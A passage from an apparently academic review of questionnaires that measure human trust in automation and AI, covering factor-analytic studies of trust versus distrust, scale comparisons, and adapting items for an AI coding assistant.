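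Some of the statements are hard to answer. One combines "The system is very reliable" with being able to count on it to be correct all the time. A doctor who finds a diagnostic tool reliable but knows that it sometimes makes mistakes would agree with only the first half. Speed is also a doubtful sign of trust, since people can trust a slow system. Although the questionnaire is about explainable AI, none of its statements cover whether people understand the system. Hoffman and colleagues proposed separate measures of understanding, so researchers can test whether better understanding changes trust without including understanding in the trust score.

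Only the statement about wariness is negative, so *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, a 2026 study of AI advice, reversed three others to reduce the effect of people who agree with everything. One became "The system is inefficient in that it works very slowly". The original was about the system working very quickly, so someone using a system of ordinary speed could reasonably disagree with both.

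Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust through research on robots. They define trust as a relation in which one person accepts vulnerability because of how they expect the other to act. These expectations may concern performance, which covers ability and reliability, or morality, which covers honesty, integrity and benevolence. The second version of the questionnaire has 20 items and added benevolence to the moral side.

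This division handles Zahedi's block-stacking game better than the Chancey scale does. A robot that helped the rival could score lower on morality without scoring lower on performance. The same could happen with a chatbot that gives accurate answers but reveals its users' secrets. The moral items suit some machines much better than others, since it is hard to rate the honesty of a machine such as a pump.

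The published evidence for the second version is thin. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* entry found that the paper met only 23% of their guidelines. The paper reports no reliability or validity figures and doesn't list the final items. It refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the development work, so the low rating applies to the paper and may be unfair to the measure.

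### Where each questionnaire puts the same qualities

Researchers comparing results from these questionnaires have to check what the subscales measure, not just what they are called. The table shows where each questionnaire places four qualities that have appeared in trust research since Muir's and Sheridan's work.

| Questionnaire | Reliability | Predictability | Understanding | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
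| Chancey | Performance | Process, in the robot version | Process | Purpose |
| Körber | Reliability/Competence | Understandability/Predictability | Understandability/Predictability | No subscale |
| Chien | Missing, according to Cui and colleagues | Missing, according to Cui and colleagues | Closest to process transparency | No subscale |
| Chinese scale | Performance | Written for performance, then dropped | Written for process, but grouped with faith after use | Purpose |
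| Hoffman | One statement in a single score | One statement in a single score | Missing | Missing |
| Malle and Ullman | Performance | Performance, as part of reliability | Missing | Missing, although benevolence comes under morality |

Predictability is the concept classified least consistently. Chancey and colleagues described performance in terms of predictability and ability, but the two statements in the robot version that contain the word "predict" are both under process. Lee and See's review had put predictability under both performance and process. If a software update made a robot's movements erratic but left its success rate unchanged, the Chancey scale might show lower process scores while Malle and Ullman's measure showed lower performance scores. The two results would seem to disagree even if people had noticed the same change.

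### Beliefs about a machine and trust in it

Most of these scores are open to the objection that they measure beliefs about a machine, which come before trust in Lee and See's sequence. "The robot consistently performs the task that is required of it" expresses a belief, and so does a statement that its method is easy to follow. Scharowski and colleagues would call these statements measures of perceived trustworthiness. A researcher who averages them and reports the result as "trust" has measured some of the reasons for trust and assumed that trust follows from them.

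The objection applies to averaging the ratings as well as to the label. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) distinguishes reflective constructs, which influence the answers to the items, from formative constructs, which the items define. If trust is reflective, a person who comes to trust a machine more should rate every item higher, and an average makes sense. But if performance, process and purpose are separate causes of trust, their ratings can move in opposite directions. Suppose an operator studies a pump while it is breaking down. On the 12-point scale, her performance rating falls from 10 to 6, her process rating rises from 4 to 8, and her purpose rating stays at 7. Her average is 7 both times, although she may now trust the pump much less.

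Malle and Ullman's measure has a similar problem, because its items cover the expectations in their definition of trust but not the acceptance of vulnerability. A patient might rate a surgical robot as capable and honest and still refuse to let it operate.

Defenders of these questionnaires can answer that the line between belief and attitude is blurred, even in Lee and See's definition of trust. Razin and Feigh suggest that questionnaires built on different definitions capture parts of one internal model. Separate scores for the bases of trust are also useful. If drivers distrust a car because they can't tell what it will do next, its designers need to know that, and they couldn't learn it from a single question about trust.

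There is good reason to measure the bases of trust, but not to call their average "trust". Körber's questionnaire measures both, with some statements about the system and its developers and others about trust itself. Researchers can then test whether people who understand a car better also trust it more, which they couldn't do properly if understanding already counted towards the trust score.

The objection is weakest against the statements about faith, because they measure how confident people are when they lack evidence, which is close to the uncertainty in Lee and See's definition of trust. The purpose subscale may therefore be the Chancey scale's best measure of trust, even if it fits its heading less well than the other subscales do. Researchers who already have data from the scale could report this subscale as faith and measure the designer's purpose with questions that mention the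 designer.

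## 2008–2025: what the questionnaires turned out to measure

The first dedicated test of the Jian scale's twelve statements was published eight years after the scale itself. Its designers had concluded from ratings of words that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse code the five negative statements and average all twelve. Razin and Feigh found the scale in about 22% of the 173 experiments they reviewed, so a mistake about its structure would affect a large part of the field.

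### Two factors instead of one

*Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust* (Spain, Bustamente and Bliss, 2008) reported the first test of the questionnaire. Sixty students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and completed the questionnaire after each of three trials. The team used confirmatory factor analysis to compare three models. In the first, all twelve statements measured one factor. The second had separate, uncorrelated factors for trust and distrust. The third allowed the two factors to correlate, and it fitted best. The students' answers about distrust were related to their answers about trust, but were not simply the reverse.

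Sixty students is a small sample for fitting a model of this size. The third model estimates 25 quantities (twelve loadings, twelve error variances and one correlation). A common rule of thumb is to have twenty observations per quantity, which would be 500 here, but the students supplied at most 180 questionnaires.

In 2023, Sebastian Perrig and colleagues repeated the comparison with an AI that estimated the value of houses. A two-factor model again fitted better than a one-factor model, but the fit became acceptable only after the team removed two statements. Scharowski and colleagues, who include members of that team, point out that the AI always behaved well. Most people who have no reason to suspect a machine will give low ratings to statements about deception and harm, so researchers can learn little from those ratings about how distrust works.

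Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analyzed 503 questionnaires from six US Army experiments in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. Only 91 people had completed the questionnaires, and 13 of them accounted for 109, so the team ran an exploratory factor analysis twice, first on every questionnaire and then on one from each person. Both analyses produced two factors. With the distrust answers reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56 in the full data and 0.69 in the smaller set. The correlation would have been close to 1 if both factors had measured the same thing.

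Wright and colleagues describe the fit of the two-factor model as good, but chi-square tests rejected an exact fit in both of their analyses. The chi-square values imply an RMSEA of about 0.08 in each, which is borderline fair even by lenient conventions.

Near-duplicate statements may explain some of the misfit. In the full data, answers to "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" correlated at 0.76, while the two-factor model can account for a correlation of at most 0.67. These two statements apparently share something that the other distrust statements lack. "Dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, and Wright and colleagues suggest that a shorter scale might work as well.

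They also recommend rewording or removing the statement about familiarity. The two factors accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in answers to it, and its loading in the 2008 study was only 0.34.

### Four videos and 1,485 people

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with a much larger sample. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 1,500 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded people who failed attention checks or admitted to giving poor answers, which left 1,485.

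Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with the AI behaving well in one and badly in the other. The good chatbot answered that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, people completed the Jian scale, with "AI" in place of "system", and rated how risky the scene was from 0 to 100. The study collected 2,970 completed Jian scales.

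| Video | Mean trust (1–7) | Mean distrust (1–7) | Mean risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

Both sets of statements distinguished good AI from bad. The AI's behaviour accounted for 45% of the variation in trust and 41% of the variation in distrust. But the good and bad AI were easy to tell apart, so the results don't show whether the scale can detect the difference between a good chatbot and a slightly better one.

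Scharowski and colleagues then compared a model with one factor to a model with two.

| Index | One factor | Two factors | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or higher |
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | 0.06 or lower |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or lower |

The one-factor model fails on all three indices. The two-factor model barely passes on CFI and comfortably passes on SRMR, but its RMSEA is far above the cut-off and is poor even by the lenient convention. These results are strong evidence against a single factor, but much weaker evidence for exactly two. A model that accounted for the near-duplicate statements might fit better.

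Scores for trust and distrust correlated at −0.70. Chance error weakens any correlation, but it explains little of the gap from −1 here. Both sets of statements were consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust), so correcting for the error would only move the correlation to about −0.77. Scharowski and colleagues contrast their figure with the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues reported, but the earlier figure described words rather than attitudes to a machine.

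The correlation of −0.70 also overstates how strongly trust and distrust were opposed for any one machine. It combines all four videos, so much of it reflects people trusting the good AI and distrusting the bad AI. The published means and standard deviations imply that the correlation was only about −0.46 among people who had watched the same video. At that level, trust accounts for about a fifth of the variation in distrust. The lower figure is more relevant to the many researchers who study a single system.

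### Two attitudes, or two kinds of wording

A second factor appears whenever answers to the negative statements are more alike than a single factor can explain. One possible reason is that distrust is a separate attitude. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust and distrust are different ways of making a complicated world manageable. People who trust disregard possible bad outcomes and take the risk, while people who distrust concentrate on them and take precautions.

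In Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, this argument leads on to the work of the organisational researcher Roy Lewicki. Lewicki and colleagues linked trust to hope and confidence, and distrust to fear and cynicism. They held that a person can feel both towards the same partner, and later writers gave the example of Roosevelt and Stalin, who cooperated during the Second World War while remaining suspicious of each other. Scharowski and colleagues apply the idea to a chatbot that writes good poems but invents scientific references:

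| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Low trust** | A new user has no grounds for either | A user has mostly seen the invented references |
| **High trust** | A user has mostly seen the poems | A user has seen both |

The distinction between the new user and the one who has seen both is useful, because the new user needs information and the other needs a better chatbot. But one dimension of trust for each task would be enough to explain the example, without treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. The user who has seen both trusts the chatbot with poems but not with references, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. To show that trust and distrust coexist, researchers would need people who feel both about the same task.

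Scharowski and colleagues also cite brain imaging that linked trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. This suggests that trust and distrust are separate dimensions but does not show it, because different mechanisms can serve a single dimension. For example, warmth and cold excite different nerve endings in the skin, although temperature is a single scale.

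More direct evidence comes from the feelings people reported after the videos. Trust scores correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings, while distrust scores correlated at only −0.17. If distrust were the exact reverse of trust, the second figure should have been nearly −0.41. Negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). This fits Lewicki's idea that each attitude has its own emotions.

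However, a habit of marking high or low numbers could produce the same pattern. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will score higher on trust, distrust and both kinds of feeling. Differences between people in this habit strengthen positive correlations and weaken negative ones, and all four figures are consistent with that effect. The correlations with a separate questionnaire about trust in the particular situation were 0.85 for trust and −0.78 for distrust, which is also consistent with it.

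Scharowski and Perrig describe several other ways that wording alone could create the second factor. Some people settle into a pattern after the first few statements and stop noticing whether a statement is positive or negative. According to one study they cite, careless answers from 10% of respondents are enough to distort a factor structure. Careful people may also interpret a negative statement differently than its author intended. For example, someone might think a chatbot is unreliable but refuse to call it "deceptive", because deception requires intent. People with no strong opinion may mildly agree with both positive and negative statements.

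The positive and negative statements in the System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, also formed separate factors. Lewis and Sauro advised researchers to keep a single score, since theory gave them no reason to separate the two. Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their own result, but argue that the theory of trust, unlike the theory of usability, gives a reason for two factors. That makes the two-attitude explanation more plausible, but it can't show that these negative statements measured a second attitude, because the wording explanation predicts the same two factors.

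The Army data provide some evidence that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. Wright and colleagues removed questionnaires that gave the same answer throughout, and those completed in under six seconds where the time was known. They also removed any in which at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers. Two factors still appeared. However, the last rule would also have removed anyone who sincerely gave a 5 to both trust and distrust, so the team may have excluded some of the people whose existence is disputed.

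The two sets of statements also differ in subject. Razin and Feigh observe that the distrust statements combine the opposites of several qualities, such as honesty and goodwill, while most of the trust statements concern reliability and confidence. The second factor might therefore measure doubts about a machine's honesty. If so, the trust statement that the system has integrity should group with the distrust statements about deception and underhandedness. In the Army data, however, it correlated at about 0.79 on average with five of the other trust statements and at only about 0.38 with the reversed distrust statements. This counts against the explanation, although people may be unsure what integrity means in a machine.

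The original form lists the five negative statements first, followed by the seven positive ones. People often answer adjacent statements similarly, so this order could also have contributed to the two factors in any study that kept it.

To separate the two main explanations, researchers would need statements that express each attitude in both a favourable and an unfavourable form:

| | Favourable to the system | Unfavourable to the system |
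|---|---|---|
| **About trust** | "I trust the system" | "I do not trust the system" |
| **About wariness** | "I am not wary of the system" | "I am wary of the system" |

Answers should group by row if trust and distrust are two attitudes, and by column if wording creates the factors. Both effects may be real, and a model could estimate the size of each if every cell had several statements, presented in random order. None of the four factor analyses could do this, because they all used the original statements.

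An experiment could also test this question by telling one group nothing about an AI's record and showing another group an equal number of successes and failures on a single task. If distrust is a separate attitude, the first group should score low on both trust and distrust, and the second fairly high on both. If there is only one dimension, both groups should score near its middle, with similar patterns of answers. Scharowski and Perrig also suggest checking whether trust and distrust predict different outcomes. For example, distrust might predict how often people double-check an answer, even among people who trust the AI equally.

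### What a single average hides

Suppose one person answers 4 to all twelve statements. Reverse coding leaves a 4 unchanged, so her average is 4.0. Another person's answers to the seven trust statements add up to 38, an average of 5.4, and he gives a 6 to each of the five distrust statements. Reverse coding turns the 6s into 2s, so his total is 48 and his overall average is also 4.0. She may have no opinion about the AI, while he is fairly confident in it and also very suspicious of it.

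Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the trust and distrust statements separately, without reverse coding, and to check the factor structure in their own data. This is good advice whichever explanation is right, because other researchers can combine two published scores but can't recover them from a single average. But the explanation affects what the distrust score means. If the second factor comes from wording, the two people above may differ mainly in how they respond to negative statements.

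The average may also be too favourable. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence that the original version of the questionnaire biases people's answers towards positive ratings. Kohn (2021) cites the study when warning that popular measures of trust may be flawed.

The averages from the four videos tilt in the same direction. After reverse coding, the distrust statements scored 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than the trust statements for every video. The bad chatbot, for instance, scored 2.0 on the trust statements and 3.2 on the reversed distrust statements. Averaging all twelve statements therefore gives a score 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than averaging the trust statements alone. A likely reason is that words such as "deceptive" and "underhanded" are strong. Many people wouldn't apply them to a chatbot that treats 50 as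 bigger than 5,000, even though it is plainly incompetent.

A constant upward bias does little harm when researchers compare two systems on the same questionnaire, because it raises both scores, but it can mislead them when they interpret a score by itself. For example, an overall average of 4.3 could suggest mild trust even though the trust statements alone average below 4.

Wright and colleagues tried to show that separate scores for trust and distrust are more informative than a single combined score. They reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with four versions of an agent that judged whether people were threats. Three versions explained their judgments, and one of these also required participants to fill in any missing reasons. The combined score was significantly lower for this version than for either of the other two with explanations. Trust was 4.50 for this version and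 5.16 for the better-liked of the other two, a difference that was only marginally significant. Distrust was 2.55 and 2.14 respectively, which was not a significant difference.

The team treats a significant interaction between agent version and score type as evidence that separating trust from distrust was worthwhile. The interaction means that the two scores changed differently from one version to another. But an interaction would also appear if trust and distrust were perfect opposites, because one would rise whenever the other fell. The single combined score detected the difference between the versions more clearly than either of its parts, probably because it averaged more answers.

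The same team found that trust correlated with the agent's perceived reliability in all four versions, but distrust did so in only one. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. The distrust correlations were all in the expected direction, so some may have been real but too small for the sample to detect.

### The Jian and Chancey scales compared

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) asked whether the disputed questionnaire measures the same thing as the Chancey scale of performance, process and purpose. They combined data from 129 students who had completed both questionnaires in one of four flight-simulation experiments. All four experiments, including Karpinsky's, used the same steering task and engine alarm.

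Because the students answered more than once, the team used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between people, such as one student trusting the alarm more than another, from changes in the same person's answers between trials. The analysis supported three factors for the Chancey scale and two for the Jian scale.

The overall link between the scales was significant but weak. Scores on the Jian trust statements predicted performance, process and purpose, with small to medium effects. Scores on the distrust statements predicted none of them. The two scales had also led to different conclusions in three of the four experiments:

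| What the experiment varied | Chancey scale | Jian scale |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of steering | Lower trust when steering was harder | Lower trust when steering was harder |
| Whether steering had priority over other tasks | Priority removed the effect of difficulty on performance ratings | No such effect of priority |
| Two tasks or three | Similar trust | Higher trust with three tasks |
| Four interruptions or sixteen | Lower trust when steering was harder, but no effect of interruptions | No effect of difficulty or interruptions |

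A researcher who had used only the Jian scale in the third experiment would have reported that busier operators trust the alarm more, while one who had used only the Chancey scale would have reported no difference. Such disagreements can arise by chance when one scale just reaches significance and the other just misses it. To show that the scales respond differently, researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

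The weak correlation is surprising because some of the statements are so similar. One statement in the Jian scale is that the system is reliable, and one in the performance part of the Chancey scale is that it reliably does its job. The correlation may be weak partly because all four experiments used the same alarm system. If they had included a good alarm and a bad one, and scores on both questionnaires had been higher for the good one, the correlation would have been stronger. Instead, it could reflect only differences between people and between trials. This can matter considerably. For the four AI videos, the correlation between trust and distrust shrinks from −0.70 to about −0.46 when the video stays the same.

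An engine alarm also gives people little reason for the kind of distrust the Jian scale describes. It may miss a fault or sound when there is none, but it would hardly seem underhanded. If most students gave low ratings to the scale's distrust statements, the distrust score had little chance of predicting anything. A shopping assistant that earned commission on its recommendations would provide a better test. Yamani and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple automation and note that the alarm's failures were random, whereas real failures usually have a cause that operators can learn about.

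To estimate the overall correlation between the Jian and Chancey scales, the team assumed a general factor behind each questionnaire. The Jian scale's factor rested on just two parts, trust and distrust, which the team found to be only loosely related. It is unclear what such a factor represents, so its weak correlation with the Chancey scale is hard to interpret. The separate results for trust and distrust are more informative.

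Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the Jian scale to test arguments based on Lee and See's framework, because its distrust statements may not measure what Lee and See meant by trust. The conclusion is right for any argument about the three bases. Suppose a researcher predicts that explaining an alarm's algorithm will increase trust based on process. The Jian scale has no statement about how a system works, so the researcher could learn at most that trust rose, not why.

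The conclusion goes too far for arguments about trust as a whole. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and "I can trust the system" or "I am confident in the system" expresses that attitude more directly than a statement about whether an alarm's method is easy to follow. Scharowski and colleagues adopted Lee and See's definition and used the Jian scale, a combination that Yamani and colleagues reject. Their choice is defensible as long as they keep the distrust score separate, as they recommend.

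The comparison also uses the Chancey scale as the standard for what Lee and See meant. But the scale's purpose statements don't mention the designers' intentions, so a questionnaire's results could differ from the Chancey scale's and still fit the framework. Eric Chancey also co-wrote the paper. This doesn't invalidate the analysis, but a comparison by a team that had designed neither scale would be stronger evidence, especially if it included a questionnaire such as Körber's, which has items about developers. Until then, a researcher who needs both an overall level of trust and the reasons for it can measure the level with the seven positive statements from the Jian scale and the reasons with a separate measure of the bases of trust.

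### A shared structure across questionnaires

Razin and Feigh reached a more optimistic conclusion about the field. They compared 25 of the better-tested questionnaires that had several factors, found the same ideas under different names, and sorted these ideas into ten factors. However, about half of the 62 trust questionnaires they identified had either no published test of reliability and validity or only a Cronbach's alpha, and a third of the experiments they reviewed had used a questionnaire the researchers made themselves.

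Three of the ten correspond roughly to Lee and See's bases:

| Lee and See's basis | Razin and Feigh's factor | What it covers | Questionnaires that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Capability-based trust | Whether the machine can do the task, and do it reliably | 19 of 25 |
| Process | Shared mental model | Whether the person and the machine seem to understand their joint task | 12 of 25 |
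| Purpose | Affective trust | Whether the machine will support the person's goals | 15 of 25 |

The match is loose for process, because following how a machine works differs from feeling that it understands you. Razin and Feigh also treat the shared mental model as something that leads to trust rather than as trust itself, although they admit the boundary is not sharp.

They then combined results from 15 studies that had measured how such factors relate to one another. After adjustment for publication bias, the shared mental model had partial correlations, which control for other factors, of 0.42 with capability-based trust and 0.52 with general trust. Faith in technology mattered most when people first met a system and less as they gained experience. One would expect this if people rely on a general attitude until they have evidence about the particular machine.

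Some of the agreement depends on how Razin and Feigh sorted the factors. They list Körber's subscale about the intention of developers under both the shared mental model and affective trust, and they note that honesty and loyalty could belong to more than one factor. Lee and See had the same problem with predictability, which they put under two bases. Another team might have grouped the same questionnaires into eight or twelve factors. Most of the correlations between factors also come from surveys taken at a single point in time, so they can't establish that understanding a machine causes people to trust it.

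The shared structure is compatible with the weak link that Yamani and colleagues found. Razin and Feigh compared what questionnaires cover and how their factors relate within each study, while Yamani and colleagues compared the same people's answers to two questionnaires. Two school tests can both cover algebra and geometry and still rank pupils differently if the questions in one are badly worded or much too easy. The 15 questionnaires behind the combined correlations also don't include the Jian or Chancey scales, so their agreement isn't evidence that those two are sound.

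Researchers therefore can't convert a score on one questionnaire into a score on another just because both are meant to measure the same factor. To convert scores, they would need the same people to complete several questionnaires about machines that differ in quality and in kind. The 62 questionnaires give 1,891 pairs, and the comparison by Yamani and colleagues covers one pair, for one alarm.

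## 2021–2026: adapting a seven-point scale to an AI tool

The older trust questionnaires were designed for pumps, alarms, cars or advice programs. Researchers who study trust in an AI tool usually adapt one of these, because questionnaires written for language models appeared only recently. Most change the wording without checking that the new version still works.

### Home-made and altered questionnaires

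*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed experiments published up to June 2020 and found thirty kinds of trust measure. Sixteen were self-report, and the rest recorded behaviour or bodily signals such as heart rate. Researchers wrote their own questions even more often than they used the Jian scale. When they wrote their own, they usually asked a single question about how much the person trusted the system.

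Kohn and colleagues see some value in single questions. They note that one question about mental workload proved as accurate as much longer questionnaires, and that short measures let researchers follow trust as it changes. But they object that results from home-made questions are hard to compare. They advise researchers who need a short measure to take statements from a tested questionnaire and cite it.

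Taking statements from a tested questionnaire doesn't help much if researchers then alter them. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak et al., 2021) reviewed 83 papers about people who make decisions with help from AI. Thirty-two of them used questionnaires with several items, 21 different ones in all. Nineteen of the 32 altered a validated questionnaire, for example by replacing a word or removing items. Eight of the nineteen didn't explain the changes, and Vereschak and colleagues found no case in which researchers had validated the altered version. Only 14 of 34 papers reported any statistics on how well the questionnaire had worked.

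Two papers that cite the Jian scale may therefore have used different statements. Trust may also mean different things in them, since only 22 of the 83 papers defined it, and those 22 used eleven definitions.

Ueno, Sawa and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in a broader review, *Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. Most of the work they found made little use of established models of trust and left out details of its methods. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on the four AI videos, cites that review's finding that only 6% of papers measured distrust.

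### The name of the machine

The most common change appears to be replacing "the system" with "the AI" or a product name. This may affect people's answers. Scharowski and colleagues cite evidence from Langer and colleagues (2022) that people perceive and evaluate a technology differently depending on whether it is called, for example, an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence".

If every participant in an experiment reads the same word, the word affects them all equally and a comparison between groups is still fair. Comparisons between separate studies can mislead if the studies used different words. For example, nurses at one hospital might rate "the system" at 4.6 in 2019 and "the AI" at 4.2 in 2026. Their trust may have fallen, or the new word may have reminded them of news stories about chatbots. Correcting for this requires knowing how much that word changes those people's ratings.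 A researcher can estimate this in a pilot study by randomly assigning half of the participants to each name.

### Twelve statements tested on AI applications

In the first study in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, by Melanie McGrath and colleagues, 270 people read short stories about AI applications that performed well or badly and rated the applications on the Jian scale. In one story, an assistant on a comparison website had helped the reader choose a mobile phone plan. The plan worked out well in one version, but in the other it had poor reception and too little data, and the reader was stuck with it for six months.

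A second study, with another 270 people, varied the application's integrity, or whether it treated the user fairly. In the unfair version of the phone story, the assistant put plans from paying companies at the top of the list without disclosing this. About 45 people read each version.

| Application | What varied | Trust in bad version (1–7) | Trust in good version (1–7) | Difference in standard deviations |
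|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Performance | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 |
| Phone-plan assistant | Performance | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 |
| Medical diagnosis app | Performance | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 |
| Self-driving car | Integrity | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 |
| Phone-plan assistant | Integrity | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 |
| Flight-booking app | Integrity | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 |

The differences were very large and appeared for every application. It is less clear that the scale responds to integrity itself. The reader who chose a sponsored phone plan also paid more than necessary, so the unfair assistant had performed badly too. Separating integrity from performance would require a story in which the assistant hides its sponsors but still recommends the best plan.

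Trust scores also helped to predict whether people intended to follow the application's recommendations. The other predictors, such as age and the version of the story, accounted for 32–64% of the variation in intentions, depending on the application. Adding the trust score raised this to 70–88%.

In the first study, readiness to trust machines correlated with trust scores only in the good versions. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a failure may especially disappoint people who expect machines to be perfect, which would weaken the correlation in the bad versions. In the second study, readiness to trust other people also correlated with trust scores in the fair versions of the phone and flight stories, at 0.30 and 0.35.

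As in earlier studies, the twelve statements formed two factors, one for trust and one for distrust. "I am wary of the system" was the exception. In the first study it loaded on both factors, at 0.40 on distrust and 0.48 on trust. McGrath and colleagues therefore used the second study to compare two models:

| "I am wary of the system" placed with | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| The other distrust statements | 0.96 | 0.09 |
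| The trust statements | 0.94 | 0.11 |

The statement fits better with distrust, but an RMSEA of 0.09 is still above the usual limit. The comparison left out a model in which the statement belongs to both factors, although the first study had pointed to such a model. It also left out a one-factor model. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless averaged all twelve statements into one score, because they thought the scale's high alpha (0.94) suggested a single construct. A high alpha can't establish that, as the earlier example of two unrelated blocks showed.

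"Wary" is ambiguous because it can describe someone who distrusts a particular machine or someone who is careful with every machine, which is not distrust.

### Three statements instead of twelve

Twelve statements are too many if a researcher wants to ask about trust after every few tasks. To find a shorter set, McGrath and colleagues searched the data from both studies for statements that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to follow the system, and whose removal would lower the scale's alpha and the average correlation between its items. This table gives the results of two of these tests for five of the statements, as ranges across the six datasets.

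| Statement | Correlation with the rest of the scale | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| "I can trust the system" | 0.84–0.91 | 0.81–0.92 |
| "I am confident in the system" | 0.83–0.93 | 0.77–0.89 |
| "The system is reliable" | 0.76–0.88 | 0.71–0.92 |
| "The system is dependable" | 0.75–0.90 | 0.74–0.92 |
| "I am familiar with the system" | 0.33–0.39 | 0.29–0.42 |

The short form consists of the three statements that were most often among the four best performers. The choice of "reliable" over "dependable" was very close. All three statements are favourable, so the short form can't measure distrust separately.

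Two more studies, with 182 and 180 people, tested the short form on the phone-plan assistant. In each, half the participants completed the full scale and half completed the short form, with "the AI assistant" in place of "the system".

| What varied | Form | Bad version | Good version | Difference in standard deviations | Variation in intention explained by the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
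| Performance | Full | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Performance | Short | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Integrity | Full | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 | 76% |
| Integrity | Short | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 | 88% |

The short form did at least as well as the full scale on every measure in the table. This is partly to be expected, because McGrath and colleagues chose its statements partly for how well they predicted intention, and the full scale includes weak statements such as the one about familiarity. The short form's alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92 among its three statements, so respondents were in effect answering the same question three times.

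Nobody completed both forms, so the studies can't show how closely a person's score on one matches her score on the other. Nobody completed the short form more than once, either. McGrath and colleagues designed it for repeated use, but people who see the same three statements every ten minutes may start to repeat their last answer. The short form is a good choice for a quick overall rating of trust, and much better supported than a home-made question. A researcher who needs to track trust over time should first check that the scores change when the system changes.

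### An adaptation for a coding assistant

Suppose a software company has offices in Toronto and Osaka, and its programmers use an AI coding assistant. The assistant suggests lines of code as they type, answers questions and edits files by itself. The supplier is about to replace the assistant's language model, and the company wants to know whether its programmers will trust the new version more.

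**Choosing the construct.** The company wants to measure trust as Lee and See defined it, so the statements should express an attitude toward the assistant. The company can measure use of the assistant separately from its logs.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detailed warnings about language models lower people's trust in them for health information. The 500 participants rated eleven statements that the team had adapted from a trust questionnaire McKnight and colleagues developed for legal advice. The average rating fell from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale when people saw the warnings. Three of the statements are about the models' qualities, and the other eight are about being willing to rely on the models, give them information or follow their advice. The "general trust" score therefore covers more than one construct and mostly measures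 intentions. Zhou and colleagues also report the parts separately, and all of them fell, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on combining them.

A questionnaire needs to name what is being rated, because "the assistant" could mean the language model, the whole product or the answer on the screen. A programmer may like the model but distrust the product because it sends her code to another company. She may trust its suggestions for single lines but not its changes to whole files. Zhou and colleagues asked about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools", which suits a study of public attitudes but would not work for comparing two versions of one tool.

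The company decides to ask about the changes the assistant has made to the programmer's files in the past two weeks, and says so above the statements. If it had asked about a single answer instead, it would have had to drop "dependable" and "reliable", because one answer has no track record.

**Rewording the statements.** The company starts from the Jian scale and changes as little as it can.

| Original statement | What the company does | Reason |
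|---|---|---|
| "I am confident in the system" | "I am confident in the assistant's changes" | Names the target |
| "I can trust the system" | "I can trust the assistant's changes" | Names the target |
| "The system is dependable" | "The assistant is dependable when it changes my files" | Names the target |
| "The system is reliable" | "The assistant is reliable when it changes my files" | Names the target |
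| "The system is deceptive" | "The assistant is deceptive about what it has changed" | Names the target |
| Suspicion of intent, action or output | "I am suspicious of the assistant's changes" | Asks about one thing instead of three |
| Harmful or injurious outcome | "The assistant's changes will have a harmful outcome" | Removes a near-synonym |
| "I am wary of the system" | "I am wary of the assistant's changes" | Keeps it for now, despite the doubts about it |
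| Underhanded behaviour | Leaves it out | Nearly repeats "deceptive" |
| "The system provides security" | Leaves it out | Programmers would think of protection from hackers |
| "The system has integrity" | Leaves it out | Programmers would think of undamaged data |
| "I am familiar with the system" | Asks it as a separate background question | Measures experience, not trust |

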